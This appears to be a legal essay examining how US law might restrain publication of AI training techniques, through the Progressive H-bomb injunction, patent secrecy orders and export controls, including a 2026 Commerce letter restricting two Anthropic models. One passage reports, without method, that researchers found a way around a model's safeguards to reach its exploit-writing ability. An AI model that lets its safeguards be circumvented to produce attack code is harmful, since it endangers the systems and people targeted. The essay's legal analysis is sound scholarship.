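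The argument can be written as a comparison of expected harms. Let *p* be the probability that publication leads to catastrophe, *H* the harm of the catastrophe and *C* the harm of wrongly silencing the magazine. A judge minimising expected harm should stop publication when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If *H* is the death of everyone, this holds even for a very small *p*. Warren never estimated *p*, and said that only time could tell whether the choice was really so stark.

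This argument has two problems. The relevant *p* is the risk that the article adds, given what foreign scientists could already learn without it. The defence affidavits mostly addressed this point, and if they were right, the article added almost no risk. The argument also undoes the usual presumption against prior restraints, because when *H* is large enough, almost any plausible story about a catastrophe will justify a restraint.

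James Oakes, a federal appeals judge who had voted for the *New York Times* in 1971, shared this kind of worry. In *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982), he listed the *Progressive* case among the decisions he examined and warned that several recent cases "foreshadow a dangerous expansion" of the exceptions to the rule. The press was less united at the time, and the *Washington Post*, which had fought for the right to print the Pentagon Papers, urged the magazine to delete the disputed passages.

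Warren's argument is more persuasive for a short delay than a long one. A judge with only a few weeks to study a dispute between physicists might sensibly hold back an article until other judges can review the case. But the injunction lasted six months, partly because the magazine's lawyers had given up the right to a faster appeal.

Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland thought the drawings made the bomb real to people, and he credits activists with driving out the companies that ran the factories. He may be overstating the effect of the article, which required a list of corrections. Still, writers in the United States do not normally have to show that readers need what they publish.

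### The documents on the library shelf

In May 1979 a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a Livermore weapons report on an open shelf in the library at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy had declassified it and a similar report by mistake, and both had been available for several years. The government admitted that one of them revealed all three concepts. The Progressive asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public.

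Warren refused. In a second opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he held that the mistake had not put the reports "in the public domain" and that the government could withdraw them when it discovered the error. He dismissed recent articles in the *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine as speculation that touched on the concepts without explaining them accurately. The government kept this opinion secret for months, even from the defendants.

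Warren relied on *Knopf v. Colby*, the 1975 decision about a former CIA officer's book, for the rule about the public domain. That ruling applied to people who had promised secrecy, but Morland and the editors had refused clearances to avoid making that promise. Its reasoning also seems to favour the magazine, because the court gave official sources more weight than rumour, and a government laboratory's report in a government library is an official source. Warren also cited *Halperin v. CIA*, a suit for government records, but a rule that lets an agency refuse to release a document a second time does not obviously let it stop an outsider from publishing the document's contents.

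Judge Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports, and he counted that uncertainty against the magazine. Arguably, he should have counted it against the government, which had the burden of justifying the restraint.

### An injunction without a statute

In both opinions Warren added that he could have stopped publication even without authorisation from Congress, because direct, immediate and irreparable injury was likely. He cited Stewart's opinion, which leaves room for this because Stewart's vote depended on the lack of certain harm, not the lack of a statute. But Justice Marshall's vote depended on the lack of authority from Congress, and Justice White also emphasised it. Warren also replaced Stewart's "surely" with "likelihood", a considerably lower standard.

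The claim also does not fit well with the rest of his opinion. When he explained why the Pentagon Papers decision did not control the case, he called the existence of a specific statute the "final and most vital difference". If the statute was that important, it is hard to see how he could have reached the same result without it. He did not need the additional ground, because he had already held that the Atomic Energy Act applied.

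### What the case decided

Warren's injunction was a preliminary order by one trial judge. He found that the magazine would likely break the law, which is weaker than a final judgment that it had. The appeals judges heard argument but dismissed the appeal without ruling on the Act or the Constitution, and the Supreme Court never considered the case. A trial judge's decisions do not bind other judges, and this injunction no longer exists. The First Amendment Encyclopedia therefore goes too far in describing the opinion as continuing precedent, although a government lawyer could certainly quote it. The government stopped trying to prevent publication, so the Christian Science Monitor was also wrong to report, in a review of Morland's book, that he and the magazine won the right to publish.

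The magazine's lawyers wanted a ruling. They argued that the dispute was likely to happen again, and that the government could avoid review forever by dropping each case once publication elsewhere made it pointless. The court let the case end anyway, without ruling on the government's new argument on appeal that "technical" information is not speech protected by the First Amendment.

Officials have since been more cautious. In 2015 the Energy Department asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to his history of the hydrogen bomb. He did not make them all, and the department did not try to stop publication, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015). News of the dispute helped make the book a bestseller in its field.

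### Comparing a paper on AI training

Suppose a private lab is about to publish a paper on a training technique that a secret government project also uses, and the government asks a judge to block it, as Judge Warren blocked the Progressive article in 1979.

The subject matter would make the request much harder to grant. Morland described the workings of a weapon that has no civilian use, whereas a method that makes training cheaper is as useful to a company translating medical records as to a hostile army. Warren's remark that the public doesn't need technical details would also be difficult to repeat, because other researchers need them to check whether the method works and whether it makes models less safe. A paper on training a model specifically to attack power stations would be closer to Morland's article. Warren noted that the Federation of American Scientists, which had filed a brief,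 had warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies such as recombinant DNA.

The immediacy requirement helps the lab less than it first appears to. A rival with enough chips might use the technique within months, whereas building a new hydrogen bomb would take years. If saving time counts as immediate harm, as Warren thought, an AI paper could meet the requirement more easily than the article he stopped. Neither would meet Stewart's stricter wording, because the damage depends on what other people later choose to build and do.

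The industrial barriers are also lower for AI. A country needs nuclear material and an ordinary atomic bomb before Morland's information is of practical use. Many companies and universities can already train models, and some techniques work on models that anyone can download. The government could argue that this makes publication more dangerous because more people could act on it. The lab could answer that the same people are looking for the technique themselves, so banning one paper would gain little time.

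The lab's best argument is that no statute applies, since the Atomic Energy Act does not cover general training methods and no similar law covers AI. The government would have to rely on Warren's claim that he could have acted without a statute, which no higher court has endorsed. Its lawyers would probably also rely on the disparity of risk, and they could cite a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But a general warning about AI is weak evidence of how much risk one paper adds, and Warren never estimated the added risk in his case.

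A paper that combined many published tricks into one working recipe would test Warren's argument about combining facts. He distinguished a "comprehensive, accurate and detailed" account from articles that merely mentioned the right ideas, so a complete recipe would be more open to legal restriction than a passing reference. The case for restricting it would still be weaker than the government's case in 1979, when Warren believed that one of the three concepts was new.

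A lawsuit could also reveal what it was meant to protect. In 1979, the Argonne physicists complained that the government's affidavits had confirmed Morland's design was substantially right, which readers could not have known from public sources. If the Justice Department sued over a training technique, every competitor would learn that the government considers it important and probably uses it.

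## Secrecy orders on patent applications

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets officials order an inventor to keep her own invention secret, but only if she has applied for a patent. They don't have to persuade a judge first, as the government did in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from printing its article. The order can apply even if the inventor has never worked for the government or promised it anything, and she can go to prison for disobeying it.

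A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In return, the owner must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes the application 18 months after filing. A secrecy order prevents the patent office from publishing the application or granting the patent.

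### How officials choose an application

Suppose the private lab in the invented case has rediscovered the secret project's training technique and applies for a patent on it. Staff at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) screen every application on arrival for anything that might affect national security. According to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing* (2023), a chapter of the manual for patent examiners, the screening covers provisional applications, the informal early filings that inventors use to secure a filing date.

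The screeners work from lists that defence agencies write. The main one is the Patent Security Category Review List, according to USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991). The 1971 edition is public, but the government has released the 2009 edition only with deletions. Items can stay on such lists after they lose their military importance. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2011 that, around 1971, agencies asked to review solar cells that were more than 20 per cent efficient. Ordinary rooftop panels now reach that level. A threshold for the cost or computing power of training an AI model would probably go out of date sooner.

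If the government has a "property interest" in an invention, meaning that it owns the invention or supported its development, a secrecy order requires only that the head of the interested agency believe publication "might" be detrimental to national security. This rule is in section 181 of the patent title of the U.S. Code, under *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*.

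If the Commissioner for Patents thinks that publishing a private invention might be detrimental to national security, he shows the application to the Energy Department, the Pentagon and any other agency the President has designated. Everyone who reads it signs a dated acknowledgment. The Commissioner issues a secrecy order only if one of these agencies concludes that publication "would" be detrimental, and in that case he must issue it.

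Congress did not define "detrimental". The Federation of American Scientists considers it a lower standard than the "damage" that an official must expect before classifying information. The agency does not have to tell the inventor what the harm would be, and nobody hears her side before the order takes effect. In the lab's case, an official could simply conclude that the technique would help a hostile military train better models.

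### The three types of order

A type 1 order applies to unclassified technology that the inventor could not lawfully export without permission, and only the Defense Department can ask for one. It allows disclosure for "legitimate business purposes", which include making and selling the invention in the United States, as long as the owner tells everyone involved about the order and gets any export licence required. A type 1 order on a training technique would therefore keep it from foreigners, but an American competitor could still buy a licence to use it.

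Type 2 orders apply to information that is classified, or that officials could classify, when the owner of the application has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must protect the invention like any other classified material and can discuss it with people who have the right clearance.

A type 3 order covers cases that fit neither of the other two types. It forbids all disclosure without the Commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes this rule. USPTO explained in 1991 that some private inventions contain information sensitive enough to classify, but officials cannot classify it because the government has no property interest in it. A type 3 order lets them restrict disclosure of that information when anyone, including a private lab, applies for a patent.

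### Living under an order

The patent office continues to examine an application under a secrecy order, but stops just before granting the patent. The inventor may not disclose the invention in any form to anyone who did not know of it before the date of the order, including her own employees, unless the order permits it. She can ask the office to lift the order, for instance because someone has already published the invention. If the office refuses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Invention Secrecy Act does not mention an appeal to a court.

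Few inventors petition to lift or loosen a secrecy order. USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) estimates that the office will receive about five petitions a year to lift an order and 20 to modify one or allow a disclosure. The office forwards them to the agency that requested the order, which largely decides whether secrecy should continue.

An order lasts at most a year, but the office must renew it, with no limit on the number of renewals, whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a war or a declared national emergency, orders stay in force without renewal and expire some months after the war or emergency ends. The emergency Harry Truman declared in 1950, during the Korean War, kept orders in force this way until the late 1970s. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies since then, but a 1976 law requires them to name the powers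 they are using, and the patent office still describes its orders as lasting one year.

An inventor who publishes despite a secrecy order can lose the patent and any claim to compensation. Under 35 U.S.C. § 186, anyone who knows of the order and wilfully discloses the invention, or important information about it, faces up to two years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000.

An inventor can't avoid a secrecy order by applying in another country first. If the invention was made in the United States, she needs a licence to file abroad until six months after her American application. If she files without one, she can lose the American patent and faces the same criminal penalty as for violating a secrecy order. Under a type 1 order, she may still file in countries that have security agreements with the United States. The USPTO's manual lists 18 such countries, including Japan, Germany and the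 United Kingdom.

The US patent office does not show applications to defence agencies if the invention was made outside the United States. An American company whose London office discovers a training technique could therefore avoid the agencies' review, although Britain has its own law for keeping patent applications secret.

### How many orders there are

The Federation of American Scientists publishes the patent office's figures through fiscal year 2024 in *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from a self-published book, *The Patent That Disappeared* (Breaking Silence Press, 2026), which credits the Federation. According to the book's website, Steven Aftergood, who maintains the Federation's figures, provided the data (Rehan, in *Breaking Silence*).

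| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | In force at year end | Newly issued | Lifted | New "John Doe" orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 (calculated) | 18 |

The 2025 figures look sound. In every earlier year of the table, the previous total plus new orders minus lifted orders equals the new total. The 2025 figures also add up if agencies lifted 30 orders, which is close to the numbers lifted in the previous two years.

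"John Doe" orders apply to private inventors whose work the government neither owned nor supported. They made up 94 of the 776 new orders in these six years, or about one in eight. There were 39 such orders in 2017 and 43 in 2018, more than in any year since 2020. These figures don't support the claim in *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a guide by the law firm Sierra IP Law, that orders have increasingly affected private technologies.

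The number of new secrecy orders almost tripled in 2024. The Navy requested 168 and the Air Force 113. Type 2 orders, which cover classified material, rose from 8 in 2023 to 94. The figures don't include a reason for the increase, but it seems to have come from work with government ties, since none of the new orders was a John Doe order.

The statistics do not break down orders by technology, so they cannot show whether any order covers machine learning. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2018 that most of the affected inventions seem to have military uses, but that the government had not released its current criteria. Only two of the 2024 orders came from the NSA, an obvious agency to object to a technique for breaking into computer networks.

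### The orders on Davida and Nicolai

The best-known secrecy orders were issued in April 1978, at the NSA's request, on two cryptographic inventions. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on a device for encrypting data, and Carl Nicolai and three partners had applied for one on the Phasorphone, a cheap scrambler that would keep telephone and radio conversations private. None of the inventors had worked on a secret project, although the National Science Foundation had funded Davida's research.

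As a university researcher, Davida talked to students and colleagues about his work, and it was not clear how he could stop without abandoning the subject. His chancellor, Werner Baum, protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June. Nicolai's group took their case to the press and Congress, and the government lifted their order in October.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, described the Davida order as a bureaucratic mistake. In Nicolai's case, he said, the agency's staff had disagreed about how dangerous the scrambler was, and he had initially chosen to err on the side of security. Both orders ended because the inventors complained loudly and the agency changed its mind, not because of a court ruling or a successful appeal. A large AI company could probably get similar attention, but one that sells to the Pentagon might prefer to avoid it.

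The episode was part of a wider dispute over cryptography research and led Congress to investigate. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) treats invention secrecy, public cryptography and the Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data as one problem, because in all three the government claimed power over ideas that private people had developed. Congress left the Invention Secrecy Act largely unchanged.

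A secrecy order on a private inventor is a prior restraint, but no court has decided whether such orders violate the First Amendment. In *Number of Secret Inventions Grew Last Year*, Aftergood (2013) thought John Doe orders were particularly vulnerable to this objection but knew of no case that had raised it. The government's best defence is that the inventor chose to apply for a patent and can accept conditions on it. That would justify refusing to publish the application, but it is a weaker reason to forbid her to discuss her own idea with anyone.

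### Compensation

Once the patent office tells an inventor that only the secrecy order is holding up her patent, she can claim compensation from the agency that requested the order, both for the damage the order caused and for any government use of the invention that resulted from her disclosure. If she and the agency can't agree on a sum, it may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and she can sue for the rest. Federal employees who made the invention as part of a full-time government job cannot sue.

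Inventors have difficulty proving the damage because they would normally rely on offers from customers or investors, and the order stops them from showing the invention to either. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), the Court of Claims accepted that lost financing, lost licences and blocked demonstrations could justify a claim. But according to Sierra IP Law, the inventor got nothing after a trial because his evidence of loss was too speculative. Sierra IP Law also cites *Hornback v. United States* (1994), in which the appeals court held that inventors cannot avoid the Act's limits by suing under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes.

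Secrecy can also obstruct the lawsuit itself. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), a federal appeals court in New York let a physicist pursue a claim over an invention for evading radar, even though the government wanted the case dismissed to protect military secrets. The judges reasoned that Congress must have expected such trials when it promised compensation for secret inventions, and suggested holding the trial in private. In *Clift v. United States* (1979), the same court refused to let an inventor of a cipher device see the government's secret documents, but kept his case open so it could be tried later if that became possible.

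In a more recent case, Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic designed a system that sprayed fluid from an aircraft to blind heat-seeking missiles. According to Breaking Silence Press's chronology, they applied for a patent in 2007 and received a secrecy order in January 2009. In 2011 the patent office found the invention patentable, and the couple later asked the Air Force for compensation, which it refused. They sued in May 2014, arguing among other things that the order was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The government lifted the order while the case was pending, and the patent office granted the patent in January 2015.

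The judge dismissed part of the suit in September 2015 and let the rest continue. The Air Force settled that December for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, which links to the agreement. Breaking Silence Press dates the settlement to March 2017 and calls its terms confidential, which seems to be a mistake. The $63,000 comes to about $10,500 for each year of secrecy, and lawyers' fees may well have used up much of it. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on the free speech argument.

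The annual statistics do not show how often inventors claim or win compensation or, as Aftergood points out, how many orders anyone challenged. In the cases above, the inventors won some useful procedural rulings, but the only payment mentioned is the $63,000 settlement.

### Whether an AI lab would ever need a patent

Officials cannot impose a secrecy order on a training technique that a lab keeps as a trade secret, because the lab never files a patent application. Developers have good reasons not to patent their methods. A patent discloses the method to competitors, and it is hard to enforce because rivals train their models in private and the finished product may not reveal which method they used.

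A lab can also publish before an order arrives. Google filed a provisional patent application on the transformer in May 2017, and its researchers posted their paper online less than three weeks later. To keep the transformer secret, officials would have had to notice the application, understand its importance and issue an order within those weeks. American law is also relatively lenient toward inventors who publish first, giving them a year from their own publication to apply for a patent.

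Even a lab that wants a patent may not get one. A training method is a process, a category that patents cover, but in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) the Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the patent appeals court rejected patents that merely applied established machine learning to a new kind of data. It did not rule out patents on improvements to machine learning itself.

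Later that year, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a patent office panel withdrew an objection of this kind to a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without losing its ability to do earlier ones. The case was one of many changes that year, when the office issued many memos, including some on how it judges eligibility (IPWatchdog's *A Seismic Shift at the USPTO* (2025)). An improved training method now seems to have a fair chance of getting a patent, although the courts could still disagree with the office.

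An AI model's weights are a poor fit for patent law. In *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014), the patent appeals court held that a set of data describing how a camera reproduces colours was neither a process nor a physical thing, and a file of learned numbers looks similar. A lab could try to patent a computer loaded with the weights, but it would have to explain how others could reproduce them. The lab would gain little from the patent, since it can protect the file by not sharing it.

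An order on the training method could still affect the release of the weights, because it covers unpublished details of the invention as well as the application. Releasing the weights would reveal the model's size and structure but usually not the data recipe or the sequence of training steps. The lab could argue that it was free to release the model if the secret lay in the recipe, but releasing it would disclose a secret that lay in the structure.

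The doubts about eligibility could leave the lab worse off than the Damnjanovics. If an examiner decided that its method was an abstract idea, the lab would have to appeal to keep the application alive, but the office does not normally hear such appeals until the secrecy order ends. The right to compensation starts only when the office finds that the invention otherwise deserves a patent. So the government could silence the lab for years without owing it compensation, over a method that the patent office considered unpatentable.

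### The next person to find it

Suppose a private lab is under a secrecy order and a university group then finds the same technique. If the group applies for a patent and its application contains a significant part of the same subject matter, the existing order also covers that application under the patent office's rules. The group may not know this until the office tells it. Its members can't publish, even though they had no access to the lab's secret.

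If the group never applies for a patent, it can probably publish. The criminal penalty applies only to someone who knows about the order, and outsiders normally cannot find out about it. Officials could tell the group that an order exists, and a prosecutor could then argue that the penalty covers independent inventors because it applies to "whoever" discloses "the invention". A court would have good reasons to reject this reading. The Act's other sanctions, such as loss of the patent, apply only to the inventor and people legally connected to her, and the broad reading would let officials silence a whole field with an order on one patent application. Telling the group would also confirm that its technique was important enough to hide.

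The same rules apply to the government's own inventions. The Energy Department could apply to patent the hypothetical laboratory's training method under a secrecy order, and the contractor company might have to seek such an order if its application contained classified material. This would preserve their claim to the invention, but until the order ended they would have no patent to enforce and could not stop the private lab from using a technique it had found on its own.

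## Export controls on models and technical know-how

A lab that keeps its training method as a trade secret will never receive a patent secrecy order, but export law still applies to it. Export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and they bind companies that have never worked for the government. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use two of its models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the licence requirement the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

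### Two sets of rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use technology through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations apply to nearly everything in the United States or made there, but an exporter usually needs a licence only for items on the Commerce Control List, and then only for certain countries. Exporters of unlisted items need a licence mainly for embargoed countries, or for users and uses that the rules single out, such as a foreign weapons programme. Each entry on the list has a code, such as 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

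The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other items on the United States Munitions List, technical data about those items, and "defence services". Defence services include helping a foreigner design or use a weapon, and the State Department considers this true even when all the information involved is public.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
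| Main subject | Dual-use goods, software and technology | Weapons, related technical data and services |
| Items on neither list | Covered, but few need a licence | Generally not covered |
| Country that counts when a foreigner in the US receives the information | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every country of past or present citizenship, or of permanent residency |
| Exclusion for fundamental research | Any researchers who are free to publish | Only accredited American colleges and universities |
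| Maximum criminal penalty per violation | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

Both sets of rules treat releasing controlled know-how to a foreign person inside the country as an export, which the EAR call a deemed export. A conversation, a document or a look at a machine can be a release if it reveals the technology. American citizens, permanent residents and recognised refugees don't count as foreign persons. If the research engineer in the invented case were a French citizen on a work visa and the training recipe were a controlled technology, her supervisor would have to check whether exporting the recipe to France needs a licence before explaining it to her.

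John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for controlling drones. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student see technical data from the project and took some of it on a trip to China. A jury convicted him under the arms export regulations, and he received a four-year sentence. In *United States v. Roth* (2011), the appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the munitions list.

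A general training recipe is much less likely to cause such trouble today. It is probably "technology", which the Export Control Reform Act defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use something. But the Commerce Control List has no entry for general methods of training AI models, so an engineer may usually explain one to a foreign colleague without a licence. To stop her, officials would have to add the method to the list, classify it, or notify her employer individually.

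### Why the rules keep few secrets from Americans

Export controls protect technology only from foreigners. If the engineer describes the recipe to an American colleague at the commercial company, she has exported nothing, and the company may use the recipe in products it sells across the United States. These rules alone could not keep the government's model from American industry or the public.

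The rules also leave out most published information. Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology and software fall outside the regulations once someone makes them available to the public without restricting further distribution. An author can do this without prior permission in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. The exclusion also covers drafts that an author sends to co-authors or journal editors in order to publish them. A lab that needs a licence to email a controlled method to a partner in Switzerland might therefore be free to post the same method online.

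Results of fundamental research are also outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. This exclusion is based on the same idea as NSDD-189, Reagan's directive on university research, and depends on whether the researchers have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A university group can usually teach its training methods to foreign students without a licence, but not if it gives a sponsor a veto over its papers. Most company research on frontier models would not qualify because the researchers cannot publish without their employer's consent. The exclusion covers only the results of the research, so if the Energy Department lent the group a controlled file, the file would stay controlled.

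Commerce wrote these exclusions into its own regulations, so it can narrow them, as it did for printable guns. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take files for 3-D printed guns off its website, saying that posting them might be an unlicensed export. Five years later the government settled the company's lawsuit, and after further litigation it moved most such files from the ITAR to the EAR. By 2021 the government was arguing in the continuing case, *Defense Distributed et al v United States Department of State et al* (Western District of Texas, 2023), that the dispute was moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files. But Commerce's published-information rule doesn't cover files that can go straight into a 3-D printer, so anyone who posts such a file for a firearm still needs a licence.

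The Commerce Department generally does not control the export of published information, but it made a narrow exception for files that a machine can turn directly into a gun. It could try a similar exception for model weights. Weights that anyone can load and run resemble those files more than a paper on training methods does, and an exception for techniques would apply to ordinary scientific writing. Either exception would face the free speech objections that courts considered in the encryption cases of the 1990s.

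### The control on weights that nobody enforced

Commerce has put model weights on its control list once, in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mostly concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, a level that few if any models had reached at the time. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries, and officials would normally have refused it, though companies based in the United States and a group of close allies could use an exception. A related rule extended the control to some weights that developers trained abroad on advanced chips.

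The entry covered neither techniques nor open models. Published weights were outside the EAR, and BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. The threshold for control would therefore have risen whenever someone released a better open model. This made sense for a rule meant to deny foreigners something they could not get elsewhere, but the rule could not have stopped an American company from publishing its best model.

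In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that BIS rescinded the rule then, but according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS formally removed the entry for model weights only on 19 November 2026. The entry was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, but Commerce did not rely on it. Citing a rule it had promised not to enforce would have been awkward for the administration, and the entry covered files of weights rather than access to a running model.

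### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with added safeguards for public use. Another American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), public reports said the method gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them.

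People who knew about the discovery disagreed about how serious it was. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and said that other models shared them. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work described it as defensive research, not a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). It also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, training an imitation on its answers. Anthropic says that the government never raised this concern.

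On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters are private, usually name particular customers, and often come before a public rule. Anthropic's letter named no customers and applied to every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

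The letter imposed a licence requirement rather than a formal ban on access. The version Bloomberg obtained, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving foreign nationals access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, however, quotes an instruction to "suspend all access" by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to HSF Kramer, Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, which left no time to apply for a licence. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from Americans, so it switched off both models for everyone.

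One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. That explains why Commerce might have acted against Chinese users, but not why a Canadian or British programmer needed a licence.

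The other provision was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act. It authorises interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and Congress expressly allowed Commerce to impose them by informing a particular company. But the controls apply to technologies the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

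His answer is easier to defend for section 744.22, which does not mention such a process. Commerce's lawyers could also cite the department's 2018 request for public comment on AI as a possible emerging technology. But a general question asked eight years earlier is weak support for a finding about two particular models, one of which had been on sale for three days.

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he found suitable safeguards in place and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an attached list. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate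 and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version meant for the public, still required a licence.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had cooperated with the department's review and did not challenge the letter in court. In the meantime it had updated its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Commerce sends a similar letter again, the company may be able to cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans.

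A rule about foreigners cut off the American public from a product for about two and a half weeks, mainly because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. The episode also affected allies. RUSI argues that it strengthened the case in Europe and elsewhere for building models at home, and notes that British companies had just announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. If more countries train their own models, more people will be looking for the techniques that Washington might want to keep secret.

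### Whether answering a prompt exports a model

Commerce did not publish a full legal argument for the letter. To defend it, the department would have had to show that the models were items it could control and that letting a foreigner use one was an export.

The first point is difficult because the statute defines technology by what it helps people make or use. Mayer Brown observes that the letter did not identify the items for which Mythos and Fable were necessary. The firm also notes that 4E091 had covered weights, not models, and that this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. Commerce could have replied that the weights are plainly software or technology, and that a model is just its weights and the code to run them. That is reasonable, but foreign customers never receive the weights.

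The main weakness of the government's case was its claim that using Anthropic's model remotely involves a "release". Users send questions to Anthropic's computers and get text back, without seeing the model's weights, code or structure. Harvard Law Review argues that this can't be a release, because BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access isn't one either. Mayer Brown adds that cloud companies have relied on BIS advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. BIS has consistently treated the use of software on someone else's computer as not an export to the customer unless the software or its underlying technology is also transferred.

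The government could have replied that distillation makes using a model close to receiving it. An imitator that collects enough of a model's answers can train its own model to reproduce much of the original's ability, without access to the weights. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models.

Harvard Law Review argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answer count as the model itself, by analogy with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. An engineer can sometimes work backwards, laboriously, from object code to the source code that people write, but the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The analogy works only for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad does count as an export.

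Distillation also doesn't justify a rule as broad as the June letter. Copying a model this way takes a great many of its answers, which is a reason to limit bulk querying or accounts linked to Chinese laboratories, but a poor reason to require a licence for every foreigner who asks a single question. Distillation also may not reveal technology in the legal sense, since the imitator ends up with different weights and still doesn't know how the original developer trained its model.

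The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, which Harvard Law Review discusses: an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop something on the control list. The theory suits hacking tools best, since the list already covers some technology for developing intrusion software. If Fable wrote working attack code for a user abroad, Commerce could argue that the answer itself was the export. But the letter applied to the models regardless of what they were asked, and most of their answers have nothing to do with listed items.

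The Treasury Department's sanctions powers would have been no easier to use. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so Treasury would not have had to treat access as a release. But those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects "informational materials", and a language model's answers arguably fit that description. The Harvard Law Review treats this as a limit that the EAR do not have. That is true of most EAR controls, but Commerce cannot use section 4817 to control technology that the emergency powers act exempts. Lutnick cited that section, so the same objection applies to his action.

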